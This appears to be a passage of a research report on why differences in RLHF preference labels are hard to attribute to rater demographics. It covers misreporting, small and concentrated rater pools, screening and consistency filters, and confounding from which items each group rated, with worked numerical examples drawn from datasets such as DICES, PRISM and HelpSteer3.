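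The number of false respondents a researcher finds depends heavily on how they check. Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 US adults through an online opt-in panel in November 2024 and applied three checks to the same people. A set of trap questions passed 9,151 of them, an automated screening system passed 5,745, and 3,977 matched a record in a voter file. A researcher would discard 18% of the sample using the first check and 64% using the last. Failing a check does not prove fraud, since many real adults are not registered to vote. Pew studied survey respondents rather than chatbot raters, but the two kinds of work offer similar rewards for finishing quickly.

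Pew also sorted the answers to an open question about respondents' own situations into categories, one of which was "Probable AI". According to its coding instructions, such answers often describe a persona, such as a retiree on a fixed income. A machine-written answer can therefore include a plausible demographic identity, and a consistency check may not catch it.

The LaMDA figures may include an example of misreporting. They list 13% of the safety raters, or about 15 of 116 people, as American Indian or Alaska Native. The share was 1.7% in Anthropic's red-teaming survey and 2.6% in *STAR*, and all three pools were in the United States. Google had tried to recruit a representative range of people, so it may have recruited more people from this group on purpose. It is also possible that some raters answered falsely, or that Americans of Indian descent misread the category.

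### How misclassification changes a gap

Putting people in the wrong group usually makes two groups look more alike than they are. Say a fraction m of a group's true members prefer answer A to answer B, and a fraction n of everyone else does. The researcher sees only what people report. Two quantities describe the errors: PPV, the share of reported members who really are members, and NPV, the share of reported non-members who really are not. (The names, positive and negative predictive value, come from medical testing.) If misclassified people label as their true group does, then

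reported members prefer A at a rate of PPV × m + (1 − PPV) × n

reported non-members prefer A at a rate of NPV × n + (1 − NPV) × m

and subtracting the second from the first gives

observed gap = true gap × (PPV + NPV − 1)

Suppose 5% of a pool of 10,000 raters belong to a group. If 95% of the 500 members report their membership and 3% of the 9,500 non-members falsely claim it, there are 475 true reports and 285 false ones. The PPV is then 475 out of 760, or 0.625, and the NPV is 9,215 out of 9,240, or 0.997. The multiplier is 0.622, so a true gap of 10 points shows up as about 6.2. False claims cause nearly all of this reduction, even though only 3% of non-members make them, because there are 19 non-members for every member.

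With the same error rates, a group that makes up half the pool would show a gap of 9.2 points, and a group that makes up 1% would show 2.4. If a study finds large differences between men and women and small ones for a religious minority, the contrast may therefore mainly reflect group size. Because PPV also depends on group size, a researcher cannot reuse a PPV from another pool. The rates at which members and non-members misreport are more likely to stay the same across pools, and a researcher can use them to recalculate PPV for the new pool.

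If the multiplier is known, dividing the observed gap by it recovers the true gap, but a small error in the assumed rate of false claims can change the result greatly. For the 5% group, an observed gap of 6.2 points implies a true gap of 7.5 if 1% of non-members falsely claim membership, and 12.5 if 5% do. Researchers who correct for misclassification should report the corrected gap for a range of error rates.

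Errors can also inflate a gap. The formula assumes that people who falsely claim membership label the same way as other non-members, but someone who lies to get the work may not. Suppose 60% of real conservatives prefer answer A and 50% of everyone else does, but the impostors choose it 80% of the time because they are trying to label as they imagine a conservative would. With a PPV of 0.625, reported conservatives prefer A at a rate of 0.625 × 60% + 0.375 × 80%, or 67.5%. The measured gap is then 17.5 points, while the true gap is 10.

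Raters who falsely claim to belong to a group can create a false gap between groups if they rush. Suppose real members and honest non-members each prefer answer A half the time, but impostors choose whichever answer comes first 90% of the time, and A always comes first. If 37.5% of reported members are impostors, reported members will appear to prefer A 65% of the time. Showing the two answers in random order removes this false gap, but it doesn't correct for impostors who answer as they imagine a member would.

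Errors in recording one trait can also inflate the apparent effect of another. In the earlier example, 2 points of the 3-point gap between younger and older raters were associated with education, which left 1 point for age. If people misreport their degrees and the adjustment for education removes only 1 of those 2 points, the gap attributed to age becomes 2 points.

### Labels the rater did not choose

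A rater's reported traits may be accurate even if the rater didn't produce the label. The three contractors Cox interviewed said people on OpenAI projects use AI to do the work despite a ban, and two said people had lost their jobs for it. One reported seeing it "all the time". Another admitted doing it and supplied what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox it removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule.

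It is unclear how common this is. The people checking the work may not use AI detection software, which an internal document calls unreliable. They look for signs such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Most of these signs appear only in written text, so preference labels, which just record a choice between two answers, are probably harder to police than written critiques.

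If two groups use an AI tool for the same share of their labels, and the tool chooses the same way for everyone, the gap between the groups shrinks by that share. With 20% of labels from the tool, a gap of 10 points becomes 8. If the groups use the tool at different rates, it can create a gap between them. Suppose both groups would split evenly on a pair of answers, while the tool picks A 80% of the time. A group that uses the tool for 30% of its labels will choose A 59% of the time, and one that uses it for 10% will choose A 53% of the time. This 6-point difference in labels is real and could contribute to a pool effect, but it comes from how often each group uses the tool, not from different opinions about the answers.

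A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. Random choices shrink a gap between groups just as a shared AI tool does, but deliberate reversals shrink it twice as much. If 10% of the labels in each group are reversed, a 10-point gap falls to 8 points. We can't estimate how often this happens from one person's account, but it does show that labels may not express the raters' views even when the raters answer a demographic survey truthfully.

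### Coarse and inferred categories

Survey categories may be too broad or may not fit the people answering. In the InstructGPT survey, 10 of 19 people identified as Southeast Asian, but the only Southeast Asian nationality in the results is Filipino, with four people. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian option, so the four Bangladeshis probably chose the nearest one. A reader who sees only "52.6% Southeast Asian" would be misled about where these people came from.

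A broad category can also hide differences within it. Suppose half the people in a group labelled "Asian" prefer a blunt answer 60% of the time and the other half 40%, while raters outside the group prefer one 50% of the time. The group as a whole matches the other raters, although each half differs from them by 10 points. Finer categories would reveal this, but each would hold fewer people, and misclassification distorts small groups most.

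Some researchers want richer information about raters than fixed categories provide. Arzberger, Offerman and Gadiraju (2026) had 30 crowd workers reflect on their own position while labelling, and interviewed five of them afterwards. The exercise showed how several parts of a person's background worked together, which a list of demographic boxes misses. But it also led some workers to change their viewpoints, and there were tensions over emotional exposure. The changes of viewpoint are a problem for a causal study, because the questions about identity may alter the labels. A researcher could ask these questions after the labelling, or ask only a random half of the raters and compare the two halves' labels.

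If nobody asked the raters about their demographics, an analyst may infer traits from names or login locations, which can introduce large errors. If a method correctly classifies 80% of a group's members and 80% of non-members, and the group is 10% of the pool, only 31% of the people it puts in the group belong there. By the multiplier above, a true gap of 10 points then shrinks to 2.8. The errors are also unlikely to be random. A surname may identify people with strong ties to a community better than those who have married out of it or moved away, and these two sets of people may hold different opinions.

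Location gives, at best, a rater's country of residence. A login from Canada may belong to a Bangladeshi citizen who works there, and someone using a remote connection may appear to be in a country they have never visited. Before using location, a researcher needs to decide whether the claim is about where raters live, where they grew up or what they are paid, since a complaint about "foreign labor" could mean any of these.

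### The privacy case against asking

Better records would solve many of these problems, but raters have good reasons not to want them. They depend on the client or the labelling firm for income, and the most useful questions are about subjects such as politics, religion and sexuality. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on subjective tasks report raters' age, gender, country of residence and origin, and political orientation, but warn that this should not lead researchers to collect sensitive data where it is unnecessary or unsafe.

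Removing names gives raters in a small pool only limited protection. The InstructGPT results list one Zimbabwean and one Albanian. If OpenAI had also published each respondent's labels with their nationality, anyone who knew the team could have looked up how a particular colleague judged sensitive questions. Data linking every label to a full set of traits would be the most useful for testing a claim about raters, but would also expose them the most.

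The law may also restrict recruitment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* states that, for legal reasons, OpenAI could not hire contractors by demographic criteria. The company instead asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about, and considered the answers when choosing among them. This gives a developer some variety without recording anyone's ethnicity, but candidates can feel comfortable judging speech about a group without belonging to it.

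Promises made to raters also limit what researchers can do later. Google told the people who talked to LaMDA that nobody would know what they individually had said, so linking their survey answers to their conversations would have broken that promise. Anyone planning to compare groups has to ask for consent to that link before the labelling starts. In one workable arrangement, the labelling firm keeps the names, and the researcher receives traits and labels under a random code and publishes results only for groups above a minimum size. Raters should be free to refuse without losing the work. Refusals leave missing data, and the researcher has to report bounds that allow for it.

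## Small, concentrated and selected groups of raters

Suppose a researcher knows who every rater was and wants to find out whether younger raters choose the more cautious of two answers more often than older ones. The dataset has 20 raters in each age group and 2,500 labels from each rater. That makes 100,000 labels, but they come from only 40 people, which is a small sample for a question about young and old people in general.

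### Counting people instead of labels

People of the same age differ in how cautious they are. Say that within each age group, the rate of choosing the cautious answer varies between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the gap between the two groups' averages is then

√(10²/20 + 10²/20) ≈ 3.2 points

If the researcher treats the labels as independent, as if 100,000 people had each given one, the standard error is √(0.25/50,000 + 0.25/50,000), or 0.32 points, which is ten times too small. A gap of 2 points would then be six standard errors from zero and seem like overwhelming evidence of a difference, although two groups of 20 drawn from the same population would show a gap at least that large more than half the time.

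Collecting more labels from the same people barely reduces the standard error. It is 3.54 points with 100 labels per rater and 3.18 points with 2,500, counting the small uncertainty in each rater's own rate. Going from 2,500 labels to 100 would therefore cut the labelling budget by 96% and raise the standard error by only about a third of a point. Recruiting more raters is more effective. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points at the usual 5% level, the researcher needs about 175 raters in each group.

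The mistake is easy to make because differences between raters can look negligible. Here they account for only 4% of the variation in individual labels. But clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per rater and ρ is the share of variation that lies between raters. With m at 2,500 and ρ at 0.04, the variance is about 101 times what the naive calculation gives. The simplest remedy is to summarize each rater's labels as one number, such as their rate of choosing the cautious answer, and compare the 40 numbers. A statistical model with a separate term for each rater does much the same.

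The smaller standard error is roughly right for a different question. If a company only wants to know whether these 20 people labelled these kinds of items differently from those 20, it has thousands of labels from everyone concerned. The larger one applies once somebody says the difference is due to age. The distinction matters for attribution, because a small team can affect a model for reasons that have nothing to do with demographics. If a developer replaces 20 raters with 20 others from the same population, the average rate will typically change by about 2.5 points. If the new team also happens to be younger, an outsider may well credit the change to age. (The same reasoning determines how many separate pools a training experiment needs.)

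Real pools are often this small or smaller. The InstructGPT team had about 40 members, so comparing two halves of it could be no more precise than the example if its members varied as much. Six university students labelled about 320 prompts each for *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of safety classifiers. *DisaBench* (2026), a test for disability-related harms, used four raters and reports that the categories each one rated highest matched their own experience of disability. Their median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, so they also differed a good deal in how severely they rated overall. With only four people, no analysis can separate the effect of disability from the effects of other differences between them.

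The total number of labels in a dataset is a poor guide to how well it can compare groups. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) collected choices from 10 people on each of 2,262 social dilemmas, about 23,000 in total. Under the same assumptions as before, the standard error of a gap between two equal groups would be about 2.1 points if 100 people had made all of these choices, and 0.8 if 2,000 people had. Readers cannot tell which figure is closer when a paper reports only the number of labels.

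*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, had 600 human assessments of its labels but only one or two submissions per language. It therefore calls its pooled statistics descriptive and says they are not independent observations.

### A few people, most of the labels

So far every rater has given the same number of labels. In practice a few raters often do most of the work, and since each label usually counts equally in training, they also have most of the influence. If w is a rater's share of the labels, the effective number of raters is

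1 / Σw²

where the sum runs over all raters. This is the number of equally active raters who would give an average with the same standard error. With 100 raters who each give 1% of the labels, it is 100. If 20 of them give 80% of the labels and the other 80 give the rest, each of the busy raters has a share of 4% and each of the others 0.25%. The sum is 20 × 0.04² + 80 × 0.0025² = 0.0325, so the effective number is about 31.

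Recruiting more occasional raters would not raise the effective number much. Even if thousands of people shared the remaining 20% of the labels, it could not exceed 31.25, because the 20 busy raters alone contribute 0.032 to the sum.

Anthropic's early preference data were about this concentrated. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data when the company looked for its most prolific workers. Anthropic then sent its high-priority tasks to a "select" group of around 30, about half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80% to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons, apparently because they were paid by the task and the Upwork workers by the hour. If the workers within each half were equally busy, the 30 people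 had the statistical weight of about 21. The main dataset, which excludes a later online phase, contained about 140,000 comparisons. In the company's red-teaming project, about 50 of 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the 324 had the statistical weight of at most 77.

Concentration also makes a demographic survey misleading, even if everybody answers it truthfully. Suppose half of the 100 raters are women, but only 6 of the 20 busy ones. If each busy rater gives 4% of the labels and each of the others gives 0.25%, women give 6 × 4% + 44 × 0.25%, or 35%, of the labels. The effective number of women is about 12, so a comparison of men's and women's labels depends heavily on six people. A researcher can weight every woman equally to learn what women in the pool think, but has to weight by labels to learn what the reward model was trained on. A study of a trained model should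 report both.

### Screening raters by their answers

Developers rarely accept everyone who applies to be a rater. Some screening tests, such as an English reading check, have little to do with applicants' opinions. Others select applicants by the same judgements that researchers studying raters are trying to explain.

OpenAI openly screened candidate raters for InstructGPT by comparing their choices with those of its own researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on both tasks. Sensitive text meant anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political and judgemental text, so a candidate could score lower for having a different sense of what is offensive. This screening is reasonable if raters are supposed to extend the researchers'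 judgement to new cases, but it makes the labels poor evidence of what the raters' demographic groups think.

Anthropic chose its select workers mainly by the sophistication and variety of their writing. Their choices later matched those of its researchers only about 63% of the time. This figure isn't strictly comparable with OpenAI's because the tasks differed, but many of these workers might have failed OpenAI's test. Selecting workers by their writing probably skews the group's opinions less than selecting them for agreement with researchers, although it may favour the well educated.

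In an invented example, the researchers who wrote the test generally prefer cautious answers, as do 70% of group X and 40% of group Y. People who prefer caution pass the test 90% of the time, and the rest pass 30%.

| | Group X | Group Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer caution, all applicants | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Share of applicants who pass | 72% | 54% | 18 points |
| Prefer caution, those who pass | 87.5% | 66.7% | 20.8 points |

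Most people in group Y prefer the less cautious answers, but two-thirds of those who pass the hiring test prefer the more cautious ones. Hiring more people from group Y through the same test would increase the group's share of the pool, but its raters would still not be typical of the group. The test also leaves fewer people from group Y to study.

Screening can make groups look less alike as well as more alike. If 30% of X and 10% of Y prefer caution, the same pass rates raise those shares to 56% and 25% among successful applicants, and the gap grows from 20 points to 31. A researcher who sees only the successful applicants can't tell whether screening widened or narrowed the gap, and should treat those who failed as missing data, with bounds like those used for survey nonresponse.

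Approval scores on crowdwork platforms can have a similar effect over a longer period. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) describes filters meant to select the platform's best workers, which required an approval rate of at least 98%, 1,000 approved tasks and Amazon's "Master" status. Anthropic also required Master status. Clients determine a worker's approval rate by approving or rejecting their work. Suppose contested questions make up 10% of a worker's tasks, and clients reject a quarter of the worker's answers to them for disagreeing with the majority but approve everything else. The worker's approval rate falls to 97.5%, which excludes them from every later study that uses the filter. How often clients reject work for this reason is unclear, but their decisions affect whom researchers can recruit through such a filter.

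*HarmThoughts* (2026), a dataset about harmful reasoning in language models, is a recent example of this kind of selection. The researchers designed a test and selected the eight of 12 candidates who scored above 60%. The test covered fine distinctions within a set of categories, and the aim was to train people to apply those categories consistently. The selection would become a problem if someone later used the eight annotators' judgments to describe how people in general see harm.

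None of this invalidates a pool effect. If a developer would apply the same test to both pools, the people who pass are the right ones to compare. But a public opinion survey of the two groups is then weak evidence about the result.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Another common filter removes raters whose answers seem inconsistent, on the theory that their labels are noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, report that such a filter flips the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their data came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

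Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme is almost no help in predicting how the person will rate a prompt, which they take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. They then simulated small panels by drawing five raters at a time, counting ratings above 50 as harmful, and taking the majority verdict.

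The 18.6% is hard to reproduce from the details in their appendix. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, which is 11% of 150. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the 18.6% comes from. Dropping half of the raters at random would also change the verdict on some borderline prompts, so the number of those changes would be a useful baseline.

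The effect on average ratings is clearer. The more consistent half of raters rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by about 6.6 points, because that average lies midway between two equal halves. Ghafouri and colleagues instead describe the full 13.2 points as the shift that filtering causes. Even 6.6 points is a large change to come from a quality check.

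Whether the filter removes noise is debatable. Li and colleagues chose prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful, so prompts on the same theme differ in how harmful they are. Someone who considers the details of each request can get a higher ratio than someone who condemns anything that touches on a sensitive theme. The filter may therefore partly remove a more permissive way of judging.

Asking people to rate the same item twice is a fairer test. Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of real instability this way. In the PRISM data, one person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Removing raters who fail this test still changes whom the pool represents, because every group includes people without firm opinions. The test also can't detect raters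 who consistently interpret "helpful" differently from how the researchers intended.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that raters' traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. If so, the filter could make a pool's labels much stricter and leave its demographic table almost unchanged. But they analyzed only 97 raters. Women's ratios were 0.044 higher on average, with a standard error of 0.024, so the plausible range runs from about zero to 0.09. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no gender difference to one as large as the standard deviation among individual raters, which is also about 0.09.

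### Differences between groups and between individuals

A fairly small pool of raters can reveal a demographic group's influence if groups differ a lot and their members are alike. If most of the variation is between individuals, a researcher needs many more raters, and which particular people the developer chose may matter more than their demographics.

Early evidence for group differences came from datasets such as POPQUORN, which Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens published in 2023. It includes about 13,000 ratings by 262 people of how offensive Reddit comments are, and about 25,000 ratings by 506 people of how polite emails are. Pei and Jurgens found that, on several tasks, ratings were associated with the raters' backgrounds.

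*PluriHarms* seems to support this. Li and colleagues found that 10 of 13 demographic and psychological traits significantly predicted harm ratings, and that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower ratings. Together the traits explained 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included, while features of the prompts explained 27%. They point out that traits could never explain much, because most of the variation is between prompts.

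Their model of the traits had a separate term for each prompt but none for each rater, so it treated the 15,000 ratings as separate pieces of evidence about the traits, though they came from only 100 people. Suppose that a fifth of the variation comes from some raters being harsher than others. If a researcher assigned 13 random numbers to each of the 100 raters, those numbers would explain 13/99 of that fifth on average, or 2.6% of the total, which is slightly more than the real traits explained. The fifth is an assumption, but the 13-point gap between the two halves of these raters suggests that it is roughly right. Some of the traits may well have real effects, but this analysis is weak evidence for them.

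In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared groups and individuals more directly. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how a particular person would rate a particular text. The five datasets they used, which included both parts of POPQUORN, had 2,614 raters in total, all American. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary number identifying the rater, or both.

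When the test used new texts but familiar raters, demographic information improved the predictions, though much less than the identifying number did. Adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. When the raters were new, demographics gave almost no benefit over the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model had been using demographic profiles to recognise individual raters. They compared raters who had a unique combination of traits with raters who had a common one, and found the large gains among those with unique combinations. For example, a dataset may include only one 43-year-old Hispanic woman with a degree, so her profile would be enough to identify her.

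This is good evidence that the four traits are poor guides to how an individual will rate a text. It is weaker evidence against a pool effect, because a difference too small to help predict individual ratings can still matter in training. If 53% of one group and 47% of another prefer answer A, knowing a rater's group raises the accuracy of the best guess only from 50% to 53%. But separate reward models that fit each group's choices exactly would score A 0.12 higher than the other answer for the first group and 0.12 lower for the second. If β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model, is 0.1, the two resulting language models would differ about elevenfold in their odds of writing A. A group difference of this size would be very hard to establish with 40 raters.

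### What DICES is large enough to show

DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, comes closer than most datasets to allowing a sound comparison of groups. In one part of it, DICES-350, every rater rated the same 350 conversations. According to *DICES Dataset* (2023), the researchers planned to recruit 120 Americans, 10 in each of 12 combinations of age and race, and later removed 19 raters for low quality. Papers that use the data variously report 123, 112 or 104 raters.

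In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) tested whether GPT-4's safety ratings agreed more with some groups than with others. The 112 raters fell into 10 groups defined by race and gender, or about 11 per group. For each group, they calculated the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the group's average ratings across the 350 conversations. They then shuffled the demographic labels among the raters 5,000 times to see what correlations would arise if group membership made no difference. This kept each person's ratings together, so the test correctly treated the rater as the unit.

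None of the 10 correlations fell outside the range produced by shuffling, but the ranges were wide. For Latina women, any correlation from 0.44 to 0.64 was compatible with no difference. Movva and colleagues therefore concluded that the dataset was too small to settle whether GPT-4 agrees equally with all groups. Individuals' correlations with GPT-4 also varied about as much within groups (standard deviations of 0.075 to 0.132) as across the whole pool (0.107).

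The same data are large enough for other purposes. When Movva and colleagues randomly split all the raters in half, the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95, so the ordering of conversations from safe to unsafe is very reliable. Earlier work on DICES found significant differences between groups in the ratings themselves, with white men more likely to call a conversation safe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), which modelled each rater's judgements separately, also reports systematic differences in the groups' safety priorities. So there are probably some differences between groups in these labels, but determining whether a model agrees more with one group would require more raters.

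### Testing many groups at once

A study that compares enough groups is likely to find a difference by chance. With 13 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 49%. Testing combinations of traits quickly increases the number of tests. Thirteen traits form 78 pairs, of which about four would seem significant by chance. Movva and colleagues allowed for their 10 comparisons by using 99% intervals instead of the usual 95%.

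*AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a way to decide whether a model can replace human annotators. Four models passed its test on the DICES-350 raters as a whole. When the researchers required a pass in each of 13 age, education, gender and race groups, only Gemma-3-12B passed, and the other three all failed in the Latinx group. These three failures are not independent evidence, because they depend on the same human raters. The original design called for 30 people in this group, so a few unusual raters could have caused all three failures. The result is a good reason to recruit more Latinx raters and test again.

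Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. With 20 raters in each group and a standard error of 3.2 points, a gap has to exceed about 6 points to count as significant. If the true gap is 3 points, only about one study in six will detect it, and every study that does will report a gap at least double the true size. If journals and newspapers mostly cover the significant results, readers will overestimate how much groups differ.

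This may partly explain why findings in the literature are inconsistent. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) lists studies of whether models' ratings match some groups better than others. One using POPQUORN found a closer match with white people and women, while the one using DICES found no clear pattern. These studies used different tasks and models, so they may not conflict, but each relied on a single dataset.

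The best protection is to name the comparison before looking at the labels. A researcher who doesn't know in advance which groups to compare can explore half of the data and test whatever turns up on the other half. The data has to be split by rater, because splitting it by label would put the same unusual people in both halves, and a difference peculiar to them would seem to replicate.

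## Who was given which items to rate

Even a study with plenty of raters in each group can find a difference that has nothing to do with the raters, because the groups may have rated different things. Suppose raters choose between a cautious answer and a less cautious one. In both groups they choose the cautious answer on 80% of medical items and 40% of creative-writing items, so the groups do not differ at all. But the labelling firm gives group A mostly medical items and group B mostly creative ones:

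| | Cautious choices, medical | Cautious choices, creative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 720 of 900 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |
| Group B | 160 of 200 (80%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) |

A researcher who compares the totals finds a gap of 28 points. Item type is a confounder because it affects both which group gets an item and how raters label it. Collecting ten times as many labels in the same way would give the same 28-point gap with a smaller margin of error.

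Comparing the groups within each type removes the gap. To get a single figure, the researcher can average the gaps for the separate types, using the same weights for both groups:

adjusted gap = sum over item types of (weight of the type × (A's rate − B's rate))

In this example the result is zero whatever the weights, but the weights matter when the gap varies between types. If A were 10 points more cautious than B on medical items and no different on creative ones, the adjusted gap would be 9 points with A's mix of items and 2 points with B's. For a pool effect, the natural weights are each type's share of the dataset that either pool would have labelled.

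Uneven assignment can also reverse a real difference. If group B's raters were 5 points more cautious than group A's on both types, their total would be 53%, and they would still seem 23 points less cautious.

### Why the trained models would still differ

Suppose a developer trains one reward model on each group's labels. If the reward models can score medical and creative prompts separately and fit both kinds exactly, they will be identical. Each will score the cautious answer 1.39 higher than the alternative on medical prompts and 0.41 lower than the alternative on creative ones. At the other extreme, each reward model might learn only a single score for caution. The one trained on A's labels would then score the cautious answer 1.15 higher than the alternative, and the one trained on B's labels would score it 0.08 lower. With the penalty β at 0.5, language models trained with these two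 reward models would differ about twelvefold in their odds of giving the cautious answer.

Real reward models probably fall between these extremes. They also have to score kinds of prompts that neither group rated, such as legal questions, and may generalise mainly from whichever kind was most common in their training data.

So an experiment that trains one model per group can find a real, repeatable difference between the models that is not a pool effect, because a pool effect is a difference between groups that rate the same items. If the two groups had swapped items, the difference between the models would have reversed. A developer who wanted a less cautious model would have to change the items, because hiring different raters would not make it less cautious.

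### When raters write their own prompts

Raters, as well as labelling firms, can decide who rates what, because in many datasets they write the prompts themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse this with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt and its two answers are the treatment, and the preference label is the outcome. No arrow runs from the user to the prompt if a researcher assigns prompts at random, but if users write their own, arrows run from a trait of the user to both the prompt and the label. Their example of such a trait is medical expertise. A doctor may ask more technical questions than a patient and also prefer more technical answers, so a reward model can't easily learn whether the question or the person explains the preference for a technical answer.

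Kobalczyk and van der Schaar want to predict how a user would judge a different item, so the user's trait is the confounder. Someone testing a claim about demographics wants to know how a different group would judge the same item, so the item is the confounder. The same association between people and prompts causes both problems.

They adapt three standard assumptions under which one can infer a cause from this kind of data. The assumption that the recorded label is the one this user would give this item is nearly trivial, but the other two are often false.

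- *Unconfoundedness* means that nothing unrecorded affects both which item a person gets and which answer they would prefer. In symbols, L(x; y, y′) ⊥ (X, Y, Y′), where L(x; y, y′) is the label a user would give if shown prompt x with answers y and y′, and X, Y and Y′ are what the user actually gets. For a comparison of groups, it is enough if this kind of independence holds among items of the same recorded type. It fails if the firm sends group A the more alarming medical questions and keeps no record of having done so.
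- *Overlap* means that no assignment is certain in advance. For a comparison of groups, every type of item must have had some chance of going to each group.

To see what happens as these assumptions fail, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used 30,000 training samples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early public preference data, which contains both ordinary requests for help and attempts to provoke harmful answers. They treated helpfulness and harmlessness as two objectives a user might have. A parameter, ρ, set how closely a user's objective matched the kind of prompt they judged, from 0.5 (no relation) to 1.0 (a perfect match). At 0.9, roughly 27,000 samples would pair an objective with its usual kind of prompt and 3,000 would not. At 1.0 there are no such exceptions, so nobody who cares about harmlessness judges an ordinary request. Ordinary reward models generalised poorly under this confounding,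 and training methods borrowed from causal inference made them more robust.

In the experiment, the researchers knew and controlled the objectives. Real users rarely state theirs, and researchers can't adjust for an objective they haven't recorded. The experiment also doesn't measure how strong the confounding is in any real pool of raters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar wrote that, to their knowledge, no earlier work on preference learning had dealt with confounding by users' traits.

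### Choice of topic in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* gives some idea of how much people's choice of topic depends on who they are. Participants chose a type of conversation (unguided, about their values, or about something controversial) and then wrote an opening prompt. Up to four models, picked at random from 21, answered it, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100.

The researchers sorted the prompts into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted the topic. After they controlled for conversation type, 11% of the associations were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

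This makes it hard to compare groups' opinions of models, because a group may give a model low scores for being bad at the subjects the group asks about. So when the researchers ranked the models by group, they used only the 1,246 participants who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. They also used only opening prompts, because from the second turn on, both answers came from the model the participant had scored highest, and people who liked different models then rated different answers.

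The groups' rankings still differed. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. But balancing the types of conversation does not balance the topics. An American and a Chilean may both have talked about controversial subjects, one about gun laws and the other about Chilean politics. Some of the differences in ranking may also be due to chance, since the researchers found that random samples of 100 participants gave noisy rankings.

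A stricter check is to look for people who happened to write the same prompt. The researchers found 154 sets of near-identical opening prompts, averaging 3.7 prompts each, or about 560 prompts in all (7% of the total). The paper gives 1.9%, which is the number of sets divided by the number of prompts. The three largest sets were all greetings. In 40 cases, at least two people scored exactly the same answer to the same prompt, and their scores were 35 points apart on average. For example, one model answered "yes" when asked whether God exists, and received scores of 71, 17 and 17. When one person scored two identical answers, the average difference was 6 points.

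So people clearly disagree about identical items. The 6 points probably understate the noise, because in nearly all of these cases the person saw the identical answers side by side. The 40 cases are also far too few to compare demographic groups.

Even a large number of matching prompts would not fully solve the problem, because people choose which prompts to write, as the PRISM researchers point out. Suppose 10% of people in both the United States and Italy hold strong views on abortion. Those people reject a neutral answer 80% of the time, and everyone else rejects it 30% of the time. If Americans are equally likely to ask about abortion whatever their views, those who ask will reject neutral answers 35% of the time. If half of the Italians who ask hold strong views, they will reject neutral answers 55% of the time. Comparing the two countries on the same prompt would then show a 20-point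 gap, even though the two populations as a whole would reject neutral answers at the same rate.

Whether a researcher should adjust for topics that raters chose is also debatable. If a developer lets its raters write the prompts, replacing the pool changes the prompts too, and the pool effect leaves out that influence. A study of such a project could reasonably report two figures, one with the prompts fixed and one with each pool writing its own.

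### Vendor, language and instructions

When a firm does the assigning, a rater's identity often goes with several features of the work at once. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe a dataset that the chip company NVIDIA built with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions:

| Part of the dataset | Items | Vendor | Extra requirement for raters | Source of prompts |
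|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Scale AI | None | WildChat |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | Scale AI | Relevant degree | WildChat |
| Code | 8,857 | Scale AI | Software engineering experience | ShareGPT |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Translated | Fluency in the language | ShareGPT |

The final ratings in the multilingual part cluster around a tie, while those in the other three parts mostly favour one answer clearly. Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations besides cultural difference. Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give strong judgements. Or the multilingual prompts, which users had sent to ChatGPT before April 2023, may have been easier, so that the answers differed less in quality. The code prompts came from the same source and still received strong judgements, which counts slightly against the second explanation, though code may be harder.

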